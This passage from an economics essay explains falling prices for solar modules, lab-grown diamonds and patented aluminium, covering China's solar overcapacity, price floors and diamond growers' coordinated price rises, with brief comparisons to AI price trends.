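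The fraction in front turns cost per wafer into cost per watt. Efficiency η is the share of sunlight that the module converts to electricity, yield y is the share of output that is not faulty, σ is the strength of standard sunlight, and α is the share of the module's area that the cells cover.

Nearly everything in the equation improved between 1980 and 2012. Efficiency rose from 8% to 15.2%, yield from 75% to 95%, and the share of silicon that ended up in wafers from 20% to 45%. Wafers thinned from 500 micrometres to 180. A typical plant grew from 1 megawatt of modules a year to 1,000.

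The savings from these changes cannot simply be added up, because the changes multiply one another. Suppose the silicon in a watt costs $100, and engineers halve the silicon per wafer and double the watts per wafer. Either change alone would save $50, but together they save $75. Kavlak and colleagues divide the saving in proportion to the logarithm of each change, which gives each one $37.50 here. For each type of cost, they multiply the log change in a variable by a kind of average of the starting cost C1 and the final cost C2, (C2 − C1) / (ln C2 − ln C1), and then add up the results across cost types.

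For example, efficiency rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001, and ln(13/8) is 0.49. The averages for the three types of cost are $3.48, $3.91 and $4.94 a watt, or $12.33 in total. Multiplying $12.33 by 0.49 gives a saving of about $6 a watt, which is 24% of the total fall in cost over those years.

| Change | Share of cost fall, 1980–2001 | Share, 2001–2012 | Share, 1980–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
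| Higher module efficiency | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cheaper non-silicon materials | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Lower polysilicon price | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Less silicon per wafer | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Larger wafers | 11% | 16% | 11% |
| Larger plants | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Higher yield | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Other plant costs | −5% | 4% | −4% |

The last column understates the importance of large plants because it measures the decline in dollars, and $25 of the $28 fall came before 2001, when modules were expensive. Cost fell sevenfold before 2001 and almost fourfold afterwards, so the later period makes up a larger share of the decline in proportional terms. If each period is weighted by its log change in cost, larger plants account for about 19% of the whole decline instead of 11%.

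Kavlak and colleagues attribute 59% of the fall in module costs from 1980 to 2012 to research and development, 22% to economies of scale, and only 7% to learning by doing, the gradual improvement that comes from routine production. They attribute most of the remainder to the price of silicon, which the chip industry largely determined in the early years.

The 7% share for practice is the least certain of these numbers. The researchers attributed only higher yields to practice and assigned thinner and larger wafers to research, though they acknowledge that practice may have contributed to both. If practice accounted for all the savings from wafer size and silicon use, its share would be about a third.

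Practice probably explains less of the decline than the name "experience curve" suggests. Selling more modules still mattered a great deal, because companies do more research and build bigger plants when they expect a larger market. Kavlak and colleagues estimate that policies that expanded the market, such as guaranteed prices for solar electricity, produced about 60% of the fall in cost, assuming that companies did half of the useful research. If company research had achieved nothing, these policies would still have produced roughly a third of the fall, through scale and practice.

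Green (2019), in *How Did Solar Cells Get So Cheap?*, objects that the method overlooks chance encounters between people and events, without which solar power would probably still be expensive. That seems a fair reason not to use the percentages to predict what would have happened under other policies. It is a weaker objection to the narrower finding about which physical changes saved money.

### Twice as many factories as the world needed

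The second price war began in 2023, and falling costs explain much less of it than of the first. After China adopted its climate targets in 2020, local governments offered solar companies land, tax breaks and finance, and the companies built far more capacity than the market could use. By the end of 2024, China alone could make more than 1,100 gigawatts of modules a year, while the world installed about 530 that year, according to S&P Ratings (China)'s *China's Photovoltaic Industry* (2026). A year later, ITRPV put world capacity at 1,460 gigawatts and shipments at 706, less than half of that.

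CSIS reports that module prices halved in 2023 and fell by another 25% in 2024. Polysilicon prices fell further, from 230 yuan a kilogram to 65 in 2023, and then by another 40%. According to pv magazine (2023), the export price of an older type of Chinese module was $0.163 a watt in July 2023. The magazine's *China module market watches 2026 export rebate signals* (2025) reports that the newer, more efficient type, TOPCon, sold for $0.088 by December 2025. Between those dates, prices reached historic lows of $0.07 to $0.09.

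The experience curve gives a rough estimate of how much of the fall in module prices came from lower costs. The world's total solar capacity slightly more than doubled between the end of 2022 and the end of 2024. At learning rates of 20% to 26%, that should have cut prices by 21% to 27%, but they fell by about 62%. In logs, the experience curve accounts for between a quarter and a third of the drop.

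The polysilicon producers' lost margins explain another large part of the fall in module prices. pv magazine's *China’s polysilicon prices stabilize amid consolidation push* (2025) gives polysilicon prices per kilogram and per watt, which imply that a watt needs about 2.1 grams. At that rate, the fall in the polysilicon price took about 0.40 yuan off the cost of a watt. If modules ended 2024 at about 0.69 yuan a watt, their price had fallen by roughly 1.15 yuan in two years, and polysilicon accounts for about a third of that. Most of polysilicon's share was probably lost margin rather than lower production costs, since plants that could keep operating at about 40 yuan a kilogram in 2024 are unlikely to have needed 230 yuan two years earlier.

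### Why companies sold below cost

Module prices eventually fell below what it cost the best producers to keep running. China's solar industry association calculated that an efficient module cost at least 0.69 yuan ($0.095) a watt to make in late 2024. The figure leaves out depreciation, so it is close to a cash cost. S&P Ratings (China) reports that the market price was below that by the end of the year. A factory whose price stays below its cash cost should eventually close, as in the lamp factory example, but most of the big Chinese companies stayed open.

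A factory can keep producing at a loss because its owners still have to pay for staff and the building when it is idle. Suppose a factory at full output makes 100,000 lamps a year, each costing $20 in materials and $10 in wages, rent and repairs, and the price falls to $25. At full output the factory loses $500,000 a year. If the owners stop the machines but keep the staff and the building, they lose $1 million. They can end the losses only by closing for good, which means giving up the chance of a recovery.

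Every company was better off if its rivals closed first. An idle line also forces its owner to write down the equipment sooner, which can make a weak company insolvent, according to Shaw (2026) in *The factors shaping Chinese module prices*. S&P Ratings (China) adds that producers wanted to protect their market share and spread their fixed costs over more modules, and that local governments quietly supported plants that would otherwise have shut.

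More than 40 smaller Chinese solar firms went bankrupt, were sold or left the market, CSIS reports, and the five largest companies cut their workforce by over 30% in 2024. Manufacturers outside China suffered too. Meyer Burger, a Swiss company, closed its main German factory in 2024 and filed for bankruptcy in 2025.

The losses continued into 2026. *资金博弈光伏周期底部，三季度主产业链亏损逾300亿* (魏, 2026), an article from the Chinese news service Yicai, covers 22 listed companies that make polysilicon, wafers, cells or modules. Nineteen lost money in the first nine months of the year, and the group's combined net loss was 31.4 billion yuan. Longi, one of the biggest, has lost money for twelve quarters in a row, and its liabilities have grown from 57% to 67% of its assets. The International Energy Agency finds that more than 90% of major Chinese manufacturers are making net losses (*Over 90% of China's solar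 supply chain is reporting losses, says IEA*, 2026).

### Promises not to undercut

Chinese officials call this kind of ruinous competition "involution". According to CSIS, they prefer the word because "overcapacity" is more politically charged abroad. Since 2024 the industry and the government have tried several ways to stop this competition.

The industry association began by publishing a minimum price in October 2024 of 0.68 yuan a watt for bids to supply modules, PV Tech reported. Companies also agreed to limit output and postpone new factories. The minimum did not last, and by early 2025 module prices were again below most producers' costs. Each company gained from keeping its promise only if the others kept theirs, and any company with idle production lines could win orders by bidding slightly less.

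Polysilicon looked like a better place to intervene than modules because it has fewer producers. In mid-2025 the leading companies planned a joint fund to buy and retire about a third of the industry's low-efficiency polysilicon capacity. Polysilicon prices rose in anticipation, by 54% between 1 July and mid-October, from 34 to 52 yuan a kilogram, before the fund had bought anything. Module prices rose much less, by about one cent a watt over all of 2025.

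Analysts disagree about how much the plan contributed to that one-cent change. S&P Ratings (China) cites cuts in polysilicon output and strong demand abroad, while PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026) cites reforms of the Chinese electricity market that led companies to freeze new capacity.

The companies formally set up the fund in December 2025 with 3 billion yuan, but Shaw describes the plan as stalled by then and later abandoned. The plan had raised polysilicon prices only while buyers and sellers expected it to happen, and prices fell back in 2026. Caixin Global's *China Moves to Rein In Solar Price War as Oversupply Batters Industry* (2026) reports that they dropped below the average cost of production. The article's AI-generated digest puts them at 30 to 32 yuan a kilogram in late July, lower than before the rally.

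In August 2026 eight polysilicon companies tried again, promising not to sell any solar product below a cost that they would calculate by a common accounting standard (Zhang 2026, *Eight major polysilicon producers in China pledge to avoid below-cost sales*, in the state-run *Global Times*). *China solar module prices steady as proposed price floors meet skepticism* (2026) reports that export prices for modules held steady in October, while buyers doubted the proposed floors. The pledge had one advantage over the 2024 minimum, because regulators were introducing cost-accounting rules that could help them punish sales below cost.

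### Taxes and technical standards

China also ended an export subsidy on 1 April 2026, when it stopped refunding part of the value-added tax on exported modules. The refund was 13% at first and later 9%. At 9%, it was worth roughly 0.8 cents a watt on modules selling for 9 cents a watt, so exporters needed to charge about that much more to earn the same.

They could not sustain the increase. In July the big producers cut their domestic quotes by another 0.01 to 0.05 yuan a watt, and some TOPCon modules fell below 0.70 yuan (김, *中 태양광 모듈 가격 다시 급락…공급과잉에 업황 '한파'*, 2026). Export prices recovered somewhat from their August lows but at the end of September were still lower than in early July (SMM, *Costs Rise, Buyers Resist*, 2026). Producers had become less willing to cut prices, but buyers still had the stronger position. Ending the refund probably hastened the exit of weak companies, but it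 did not set a floor under prices.

Weak demand made all these measures harder to sustain. China installed 111 gigawatts of solar power in the first nine months of 2026, 54% less than a year earlier. Polysilicon producers cut production sharply and expected to run at about 35% of capacity in October. They still had about 587,000 tonnes in stock at the end of that month, about six and a half months of supply at the rate forecast for November.

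From January 2027, China will enforce national standards for solar factories' energy use and the efficiency of their products. These rules are more likely to work than the earlier promises because they remove plants from the market instead of relying on competitors to give up sales. Tongwei, the largest loss-maker of 2026, told investors that it expects outdated capacity to leave the industry gradually once the standards apply. In the short run, the standards have pushed prices down. Module export prices slipped in November as manufacturers cleared out less efficient stock, according to *China's TOPCon solar module export prices slip* (2026).

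### American minimum prices

In August 2026 President Trump announced minimum US import prices of $0.38 a watt for modules, $0.22 a watt for cells and $21 a kilogram for polysilicon, whatever the country of origin. They apply from 4 December. Importers also pay a 15% duty on modules and cells, which brings the minimum price of an imported module to about $0.44 a watt, roughly five times the Chinese export price.

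Earlier American duties applied to particular countries, and Chinese manufacturers responded by moving their factories elsewhere. Moving between foreign countries doesn't avoid a minimum price that covers all of them. In *US Section 232 solar import hurdles*, Bernreuter expects the minimum to raise the price of most modules in the US by 20% to 60%. The foreign seller receives the extra money from a minimum price, and the American government receives only the duty. Bernreuter also cites a 2024 study that found a module made entirely in the US could sell for about $0.30 if factories were large enough, so the new minimum is well above what efficient local production might need.

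The European Union agreed a similar minimum price with Chinese exporters in 2013. According to Bernreuter, it came too late for European manufacturers, limited imports so tightly that it stifled the market, and had no industrial policy to support it. The American minimum avoids at least the last problem, since the US already gives manufacturers tax credits. It will probably hold inside the US, where customs officers can enforce it, but it may lower prices elsewhere. Before it took effect, buyers rushed to stock up on Chinese cells. Cell prices then slipped as that rush slowed and Chinese demand weakened, according to *China's TOPCon M10 cell prices slip as export rush fades* (2026).

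### The floor that held

Since 2024, cash cost has been the most reliable limit on the world price. According to 陆 (2026), in *光伏六巨头前三季度亏损250亿元*, the wafer maker TCL Zhonghuan said in its report on the third quarter of 2026 that prices of the main products were moving within a narrow range around cash cost. All six of the largest companies lost money in that quarter, but five of them lost less than in the quarter before.

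Cash cost can rise. Solar cells need silver for their electrical contacts, and a TOPCon cell uses about 10 milligrams a watt. Silver reached a record $3,729 a kilogram in January 2026, which made the silver in each watt worth 3.7 cents. At June's lower price it was worth 2.5 cents, still more than a quarter of a module's price per watt. Producers are replacing some of the silver with copper, but in the meantime a rise in the price of silver raises every producer's cash cost, and with it the floor under module prices.

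### Two speeds of decline

The annual log rates show how unusual the price wars were.

| Period | Price | Annual log rate | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975–2022 | Module price per watt, after inflation | 0.13 | 12% |
| 1975–1988 | Same series | 0.19 | 17% |
| 1988–2004 | Same series | 0.05 | 5% |
| 2004–2008 | Same series, during the silicon shortage | 0.00 | 0% |
| 2008–2012 | Same series, end of the shortage and first price war | 0.37 | 31% |
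| 2012–2022 | Same series | 0.13 | 12% |
| 2023–2024 | Module price in CSIS's figures, second price war | 0.49 | 39% |
| 2025 | Average spot price at year end in ITRPV's figures, after inflation | −0.09 | 9% rise |

Module prices fell almost four times as fast during the price war of 2023 and 2024 as they did over the long decline. The rate of 0.49 is close to the 0.51 that Zhu estimated for the quality-adjusted list price of AI, and about a fifth of the 2.6 that Emberson and Roodman estimated for the cost of a fixed benchmark score. But module prices fell that fast for only two years. By the end of 2024 they had reached cash cost, which left producers no margin to cut.

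## New producers and lost scarcity: lab-grown diamonds

For several years, the price of lab-grown diamonds had almost no connection to the cost of making them, whereas the price of solar modules always had some. Sellers priced them at a discount to mined diamonds, which were expensive because they were scarce and because De Beers, the company that dominated the trade for decades, managed the supply. Then factories in China and India began growing diamonds in large quantities. The wholesale price fell 96% in under eight years, and most of the remaining price was the cost of growing, cutting and trading the stones.

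A lab-grown diamond is chemically and visually identical to a mined one but forms in weeks. A carat, the trade's unit for both, is a fifth of a gram. The price of rough (the uncut crystal), the wholesale price of a polished stone and the retail price have moved very differently.

### A price borrowed from mined stones

Around 2018 lab-grown diamonds sold for about 20% less than mined ones, according to Biesheuvel (2023), in *Diamond demand is falling so fast*. Suppose a mined stone sells for $5,000 and a similar lab-grown stone costs $500 to make. At a 20% discount the grower receives $4,000, of which $3,500 is margin. A second grower can charge $3,500 and still make $3,000 on each stone, and a third can undercut both at $3,000. Two lamp factories undercut each other down to marginal cost in the same way, but diamond prices start much further above cost.

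By September 2023 the discount had grown to about 80%, and the wholesale price of polished stones had more than halved that year. The Gemological Institute of America's *Laboratory-Grown Diamonds* reports that the consulting firm Bain had expected prices to fall until the lab-grown and mined markets separated, as had happened with coloured gemstones. Growers other than De Beers told Bain that demand exceeded supply and that prices were not dropping. They may have been right at the time, but a shortage with such wide margins gives companies a reason to build more reactors.

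### Two ways to grow a diamond

Growers use two methods. In the high-pressure, high-temperature method (HPHT), a press squeezes carbon and molten metal around a small diamond seed, in conditions like those deep underground, and the carbon crystallises on the seed. In chemical vapour deposition (CVD), microwaves break up a carbon-bearing gas, and carbon settles on a thin diamond plate layer by layer.

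Almost all HPHT stones come from China, and India grows most CVD stones. HPHT is the cheaper method, according to INSTORE's *Wholesale Lab-Grown Diamond Prices Drop 9% in Q3*, and it dominates polished stones of one carat or less. Stones of two carats or more are mostly CVD.

Chinese companies had a head start because they already made synthetic diamond for cutting and grinding tools. In *回到物理学坐标上!培育钻石以极致导热,扛起AI芯片散热重任* (冯, 2026), the economist Pan Helin describes the technical barriers to making synthetic diamond as real but not especially high overall. India already cut and polished about 90% of the world's diamonds, so its producers had buyers for new rough stones nearby.

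Output of lab-grown diamonds grew about tenfold in five years. The Jerusalem Post's *Lab-grown diamond prices plunge 96% as global production surges* gives about 6 million carats of jewellery quality in 2020, and IDEX Online's *Growers Capture Just 3% of Lab Grown Market* gives 69.4 million in 2025, compared with 98.8 million carats of mined rough. The 69.4 million figure comes from the diamond industry analyst Edahn Golan, who finds that India grew about 8% more carats than China in 2025. A Chinese industry report that 冯 cites puts China's share of world capacity at 63%, but it puts world capacity at only 40 million carats, well below Golan's estimate of output, so the two figures must measure different things.

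Golan's figures show the cost gap between the methods. Growing diamonds cost $392 million in India and $274 million in China. India grew only 8% more carats, so each carat cost about a third more there. The world average was $10.85 a carat, and a Chinese carat probably cost between $8 and $9.50, depending on how many carats other countries grew.

### Golan's wholesale index

Golan has tracked wholesale prices since July 2018. By the second quarter of 2026 his index had fallen 96%, according to the jewellery trade magazine JCK (2026). (The Jerusalem Post measures the 96% fall from 2020, which is probably a mistake about when the index began.) A 96% fall over a little under eight years is an annual log rate of decline of 0.41, or about 34% a year.

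The total is approximate because it depends on how Golan joined prices for two kinds of stones. INSTORE's *LGD Prices Record Smallest Quarterly Decline Since Introduction* mentions that his list began with cheap uncertified stones and now covers larger, certified ones. De Beers put the wholesale fall at 90% between 2018 and May 2025, a log rate of about 0.34 per year. Golan's index implies about 0.45 per year over the same period.

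The yearly falls have become much smaller.

| Period | Fall in wholesale price | Annual log rate |
|---|---|---|
| Year to second quarter of 2025 (one- to three-carat rounds) | 42% | 0.54 |
| Year to third quarter of 2025 | 37% | 0.46 |
| Year to fourth quarter of 2025 | 26% | 0.30 |
| Year to first quarter of 2026 | 14% | 0.15 |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | 13% | 0.14 |
| July 2018 to second quarter of 2026 | 96% | 0.41 |

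The quarterly figures suggest a sharper slowdown than this. Wholesale prices fell 9% in the third quarter of 2025 and 4.7% in the fourth, which compounds to 13%. Those two quarters account for the whole fall in the year to the second quarter of 2026, so the average price can hardly have moved in the first half of 2026. This estimate is approximate because the averages cover a changing mix of sizes.

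Production experience could explain between two fifths and half of the 96% fall in the wholesale price, measured in logs, if lab-grown diamonds had the same learning rates as solar modules, 20% to 26%. If output grew as steadily before 2020 as it did afterwards, cumulative output rose by about 63% a year, or 0.7 doublings. At those learning rates, cost would then fall at a log rate of 0.16 to 0.21 a year. Nobody has established the true learning rate for diamonds, but the calculation makes it likely that a large part of the fall came from sellers losing the margin they had earned while mined diamonds set the price.

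Lab-grown diamond prices fell at a log rate of 0.41, a little below Zhu's 0.51 for the quality-adjusted list price of AI. Solar module prices fell at a similar rate during their price wars, but only for two to four years at a time. Diamond prices fell that fast for seven years because they started so far above cost.

### Lightbox

De Beers joined the lab-grown market in 2018 with a brand called Lightbox and deliberately priced its stones low, at $800 a carat whatever their size. Mined diamonds cost more per carat as they get bigger, because big ones are rarer. De Beers hoped the flat price would lead shoppers to see lab-grown stones as manufactured products without that rarity, and as a separate kind of product from mined diamonds.

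In May 2024 Lightbox cut its prices by 25% to 40%, to between $500 and $900 a carat depending on quality, as National Jeweler's *Lab-Grown Diamond Brand Lightbox Cuts Prices by 25 to 40%* (2024) reports. Golan said the new prices were still well above Lightbox's costs. A month later De Beers announced that it would stop making the stones, because wholesale prices had fallen below Lightbox's production costs, according to Rogelberg (2024), in *The diamond industry is ‘in trouble’ after prices sunk 6% this year*. Both accounts can be true, because Lightbox could still make money selling its own stones to the public even though a new rival could buy equivalent stones wholesale for less than it cost De Beers to grow them.

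De Beers Group (2025) announced in May 2025 that it would close its lab-grown diamond brand, Lightbox, and said wholesale prices were moving towards "a cost-plus model", meaning production cost plus a modest margin. Chief executive Al Cook says in Rubel & Ménasché's *De Beers Shutting Down Lightbox, Its Lab-Grown Diamond Business* that shoppers could by then buy a lab-grown diamond in a supermarket for $200. The Lightbox plant in Oregon went to Element Six, the De Beers subsidiary that makes diamond for industrial uses.

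The wholesale market for lab-grown diamonds came to resemble De Beers' flat per-carat pricing for Lightbox, but at a small fraction of the price. In March 2025, the average wholesale price per carat differed by only about 10% between one-carat and two-carat stones.

In 2023 Paul Rowley, who ran De Beers' diamond trading, wrongly predicted that lab-grown stones would become too cheap to compete for engagement rings. In 2025, 53% of the engagement rings sold by American specialty jewellers had lab-grown stones, though these rings brought in only 27% of the jewellers' engagement-ring revenue.

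### Who kept the difference

Shop prices fell more slowly than wholesale prices. The average one-carat lab-grown diamond sold for $3,410 in 2020 and $892 at the start of 2025 (Morris, 2025, *Diamond prices are tumbling*). By 2026 the price was $792. From 2020 to 2026 it fell about 22% a year, a log rate of about 0.24.

Jewellers kept a growing share of the price. National Jeweler's *State of Diamonds* (2025) reports that jewellers' gross margin on loose lab-grown stones (the share of the price left after paying for the stone) rose from 40–50% in 2020 to as much as 70%. Golan put the margin at 74% in the second quarter of 2025 and 79% in the third. At 79%, a stone that cost the shop $200 sells for about $950.

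JCK's *Lab-Grown Diamond Wholesale Prices Are in Freefall; Retail Margins May Be Next* (2026) cites another analyst, Paul Zimnisky, who found a retail markup of more than 80% above wholesale, almost unchanged between 2025 and 2026. An 80% markup is a gross margin of only 44%. JCK probably described a margin as a markup, because Zimnisky's figure is very close to Golan's margin.

Between 2020 and 2025, the shop's share of the retail price rose, but its profit per stone fell. In 2020 the shop kept roughly $1,400 to $1,700 on a one-carat stone. At the start of 2025 it paid $207 for a stone that sold for $892, so it kept $685. Per carat, shoppers therefore received all of the shop's saving on wholesale costs and some of its former profit. Joseph (2025), in *Lab-Grown Diamond Wholesale Prices Decline Further in 2025*, similarly reports that margins rose but total gross profits did not.

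Jewellers kept up their profit per stone by selling larger stones. The best-selling stone in the second quarter of 2025 weighed 2.23 carats and sold for $917 a carat at a 74% margin, which earned the shop about $1,500, roughly what it had made on a one-carat stone five years earlier. Shoppers came with a budget and bought as large a diamond as it would cover. In 2025 the average centre stone of a lab-grown engagement ring reached 2.26 carats, while the average price of the ring fell by only 8%, to $2,448. Customers on OpenRouter similarly used most of the fall in AI prices to buy better models.

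Golan's estimates for the whole world in 2025 show where the money went.

| Part of the retail price of lab-grown diamonds | Value in 2025 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of growing the rough | $0.75 billion | 6% |
| Growers' margin | $0.38 billion | 3% |
| Cutting and polishing | $1.23 billion | 10% |
| Wholesalers' margin and costs | $1.89 billion | 15% |
| Retailers' margin and costs | $8.15 billion | 66% |
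| Total | $12.4 billion | 100% |

The total excludes the gold and the setting. With them, sales of finished jewellery came to $23.8 billion. The last two rows are not profit, since they also cover shops, staff, certificates and advertising. Even so, polishing a stone now costs more than the rough is worth, and the growers, whose reactors caused the price collapse, receive very little.

Wholesalers also bear most of the risk of further price falls. Many jewellers take stones on consignment and pay for them only if the stones sell. Golan describes jewellers returning stones when prices drop, then collecting new ones for less a few days later. The dealer who bought the returned stones at the old price takes the loss. The ratio of lab-grown stock to sales at American jewellers rose from under 10% in 2020 to nearly 50%, and Golan worries that shops will return much of that stock at once, which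 would push wholesale prices down again.

De Beers expects retail margins on lab-grown diamonds to shrink as shoppers learn the wholesale cost, but shoppers have already had several years to learn it. Most people buy an engagement ring only once or twice in their lives, and mined stones still cost several times as much, so a lab-grown diamond priced at five times its wholesale cost looks like a bargain.

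### Where the cutting stopped

Chinese HPHT growers stopped cutting the price of rough diamonds in the second half of 2025, after it had fallen to $10 to $15 a carat. INSTORE describes this as a collective halt, and IDEX Online reports that a group of growers joined forces to protect their profits. Wholesale prices of small polished stones then rose 10% to 20%.

The effect depended on size. In the second quarter of 2026, one-carat rounds cost 1% more than a year earlier, while rounds of 1.5 to 1.99 carats cost 11% less and two-carat rounds 20% less, according to INSTORE's *The Q2 2026 LGD Wholesale Price List* (2026). High-quality three-carat stones sold for $126 a carat in the first quarter, 30% less than in 2025. Growers had more margin left to lose on larger stones, most of which are made by CVD, and CVD growers did not take part in the Chinese halt. HPHT growers are also learning to make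 bigger stones, so competition in those sizes will probably increase.

Growers seem to have stopped cutting prices at roughly this level because of their costs, and to have stopped together and slightly early because of an agreement. Rough diamonds at $10 to $15 were close to the world's average growing cost of $10.85, and some growers must have been losing money. But the average Chinese grower was probably spending less than $9.50 and could have cut prices a little further. Golan's growing cost may leave out some of the price of the reactors, in which case there was less room to cut.

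The evidence for coordination is stronger for the price increases that followed. By July 2026 some Chinese producers had raised rough prices by at least 30%, and the American grower Diamond Foundry had raised its prices by about 25%. Golan called these increases "opportunistic moves in a consolidating market", since production costs were very low.

In November a subsidiary of Huanghe Whirlwind, a large Chinese producer, raised its price for rough gem diamonds by another 10%. In a letter to customers, it attributed the increase to production costs and the stronger yuan, but the company also told reporters that it sets prices by the market, according to National Business Daily's *培育钻石毛坯涨价？* (2026). Costs and the currency were probably not the main reason, because they should also have affected its other diamond products, and it did not change those prices.

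In Securities Daily's *下游需求旺盛 培育钻石涨价* (2026), a manager at another leading producer says the November price rise was coordinated across the industry, with several makers moving together and only a few publishing letters. The manager adds that capacity was flat while demand kept growing. CFi.CN's *培育钻石毛坯再提价* (2026) counts the November rise as the fifth round of joint price rises in about two years. It links these rises to a pledge against "involution", the word that Chinese officials also use for the solar price war.

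Profits also recovered. Liliang Diamond's net profit nearly quadrupled to 181 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026. The company credits higher sales volume, and it also sells industrial diamond, so higher gem prices don't explain all of the increase.

Agreements of this kind often fail. Gujarat Samachar's *Price for lab-grown diamond hiked by 25% despite decline in demand* (2025) reports that manufacturers in the Indian state of Gujarat met in April 2025 and agreed to raise prices by up to 25%. But Golan's index fell by 6.7% in that quarter and 9% in the next. China's solar companies made several such promises, with little effect.

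The Chinese diamond growers had some advantages over both. Their price was already near cost, so nobody could undercut them by much. Weak growers were closing or selling out to larger ones. Demand was also growing, and American jewellers sold 25% more lab-grown pieces in 2025. Solar factories, by contrast, had twice the capacity the world needed.

Rough also made up only about 9% of the diamonds' retail value in 2025, so a 30% rise in its price adds less than 3% to that value even if every seller passes on the increase. National Business Daily found that some brands were selling diamond jewellery at half price in November 2026 while the price of rough was rising. Because shoppers barely notice such a rise, growers lose few sales to it.

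New uses for diamond may help keep gem prices from falling further. Diamond conducts heat about five times as well as copper, and several Chinese producers now sell or test diamond parts for cooling AI chips. Liliang Diamond has moved more than a billion yuan into this business from funds it had raised for growing gems. The cooling market was worth only about $37 million in 2025. A brokerage forecasts $15.2 billion by 2030, but that is a guess, since hardly any of the orders exist yet. The investment already matters for gems because it diverts money from new gem capacity.

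The halt is about a year old. Rough prices rose while polished prices for bigger stones were still falling and jewellers held a lot of stock, so polishers will resist paying more. If the agreement broke down, a price floor near cost would probably hold, but the 30% rise since the halt might not.

### What happened to mined diamonds

The price of a one-carat mined diamond has more than halved since the start of 2022, a log rate of about 0.15 a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Welcome to the era of the 'very affordable' diamond* (2026). Randall (2026), in *Diamonds may not be forever, at least in value terms*, reports a 51% fall from the post-pandemic peak. Diamond World's *Diamond Prices Hit Two-Decade Low as Lab-Grown Supply Reshapes Market* (2026) estimates a smaller fall in wholesale prices, to 30% to 40% below their 2021 peaks, but this is still their lowest level in more than twenty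 years.

De Beers cut its rough prices again in January 2026, by an estimated 10% to 15%, according to Jing Daily's *De Beers slashes rough diamond prices by 10-15%* (2026). In July it suspended production at South Africa's biggest diamond mine. Its parent company, Anglo American, wants to sell De Beers and had already reduced the company's book value from $4.1 billion to $2.3 billion.

People in the trade disagree about how much of the slump lab-grown stones caused. Ankur Daga, who runs the online jeweller Angara, called their rapid growth "the core issue" in 2024. Anglo American's chief executive blamed the economic cycle, and Rowley of De Beers conceded only "a little bit of cannibalization". Anglo American is trying to sell De Beers, so it has a reason to call the slump temporary. But there were other causes. Shoppers had bought a lot of jewellery during the pandemic and then went back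 to spending on travel, Chinese demand weakened, and fewer couples were getting engaged.

Neither side quantified this, but prices by size offer some evidence. A general slump in demand should lower prices for every size, while lab-grown stones should lower them most for the sizes where shoppers most often choose lab-grown. In the year to July 2023, De Beers cut the price of rough diamonds used for one- and two-carat American engagement stones from about $1,400 a carat to $850, or 39%. Its average selling price across all rough fell from $213 to $163, or 23%. In logs, the fall in the average accounts for a little over half of the fall for engagement stones, leaving somewhat under half for causes specific to them. This estimate is crude because the average also depends on which stones De Beers sold, and lab-grown stones had probably lowered it a little too.

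The same pattern appeared in 2026. GJEPC's *The Uptick in Large Rough* (2026) reports Zimnisky's finding that prices for rough of five to nine carats rose by more than 10% in the first months of the year, while prices for the sizes cut into half-carat to 1.25-carat solitaires fell by 7% to 9%. Buyers of those smaller solitaires can get a lab-grown diamond of two carats or more for less money. Some of the gap arose instead because miners had cut output and large rough was in short supply.

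Lab-grown competition therefore explains perhaps half of the fall in the price of ordinary mined engagement stones, and much less of the fall for the largest ones. The separation of the mined and lab-grown markets has also begun to help miners. Rapaport's *Diamond Price Recovery Broadens Further in August* (2026) shows that asking prices for one-carat mined stones rose 0.5% in August, their first rise since before May 2025, as miners produced less and some consumers reportedly became less interested in lab-grown diamonds.

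## Prices where few producers control supply: aluminium, synthetic indigo and memory chips

Solar and diamond producers could not protect their prices because new factories kept opening. In aluminium, synthetic indigo and memory chips, patents, agreements or bankruptcies kept the number of sellers small. Production costs fell steeply in these industries too, but sellers had more control over how much of the saving they passed on to buyers.

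### Aluminium under patent

Aluminium cost $17 a pound in 1850 and $8 in 1887, according to Plunkert's *Aluminum*, a price history from the US Geological Survey (USGS). It is the most plentiful metal in the earth's crust, but for decades chemists could extract it from its ore only in tiny amounts. In the early 1880s American makers produced 1,000 to 3,000 troy ounces, or about 70 to 200 pounds. The metal cost about as much as silver, according to the American Chemical Society's *Production of Aluminum*.

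In 1886 Charles Martin Hall, working in Ohio, produced aluminium by passing an electric current through aluminium oxide dissolved in molten cryolite, a mineral. Paul Héroult developed a similar process in France at the same time. By 1895 American output had reached a million pounds and the price was $0.59 a pound. In 1898 the price was $0.31, 96% lower than eleven years earlier, an annual log rate of decline of 0.30.

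These figures would fit an experience curve with a learning rate of 17% to 19%, close to the rate for solar modules. But one invention both made the metal cheaper and started the growth in output, so the good fit is weak evidence of learning from practice.

Nearly all of this fall happened while one American company held the patent. Hall's firm, later called Alcoa, had the right to stop anyone else in the United States from using his process until 1906, although patent disputes went on until 1903, according to the magazine Distillations. A sole seller can still gain by cutting its price if buyers respond strongly enough. The response is the price elasticity, the percentage rise in quantity bought when the price falls by one percent. If the elasticity e is constant and greater than 1, a sole seller with marginal cost c earns most by charging

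P = c × e / (e − 1)

With an elasticity of 2, the seller's most profitable price is twice the marginal cost, so a lamp that costs $20 to make sells for $40. If an invention cuts the marginal cost to $2, the most profitable price becomes $4. The seller earns $2 on each lamp instead of $20 but sells a hundred times as many, so its profit before fixed costs rises tenfold. The price falls 90% without any competition, but buyers still pay twice the marginal cost.

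Aluminium's early history fits this reasoning. When the metal sold for $8 a pound it had few established uses, and the USGS's *Metal Prices in the United States Through 2010* (2013) explains that producers kept the price low to encourage its use. The price stopped falling in 1898. From 1899 to 1906 producers held it nearly steady, rising only from $0.33 to $0.36, at a level that let aluminium compete with copper in electrical equipment.

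Price changes around the end of the patents suggest how much margin was left. Hall's patent expired in April 1906, but Alcoa also had an exclusive licence to Bradley's patent on smelting without an external source of heat. In *United States v. Aluminum Co. of America* (1945), the Second Circuit, a US appeals court, found that nobody else could compete in practice until Bradley's patent expired in February 1909. The price rose to $0.45 in 1907, fell to $0.29 in 1908 and averaged $0.22 in 1909. It then stayed between $0.19 and $0.24 until the First World War.

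The recession after the financial panic of 1907 explains some of that drop, and costs may have fallen too. But the price did not return to its 1906 level when the economy recovered, so part of the old price was probably margin that the patents had protected.

### Aluminium after the patents

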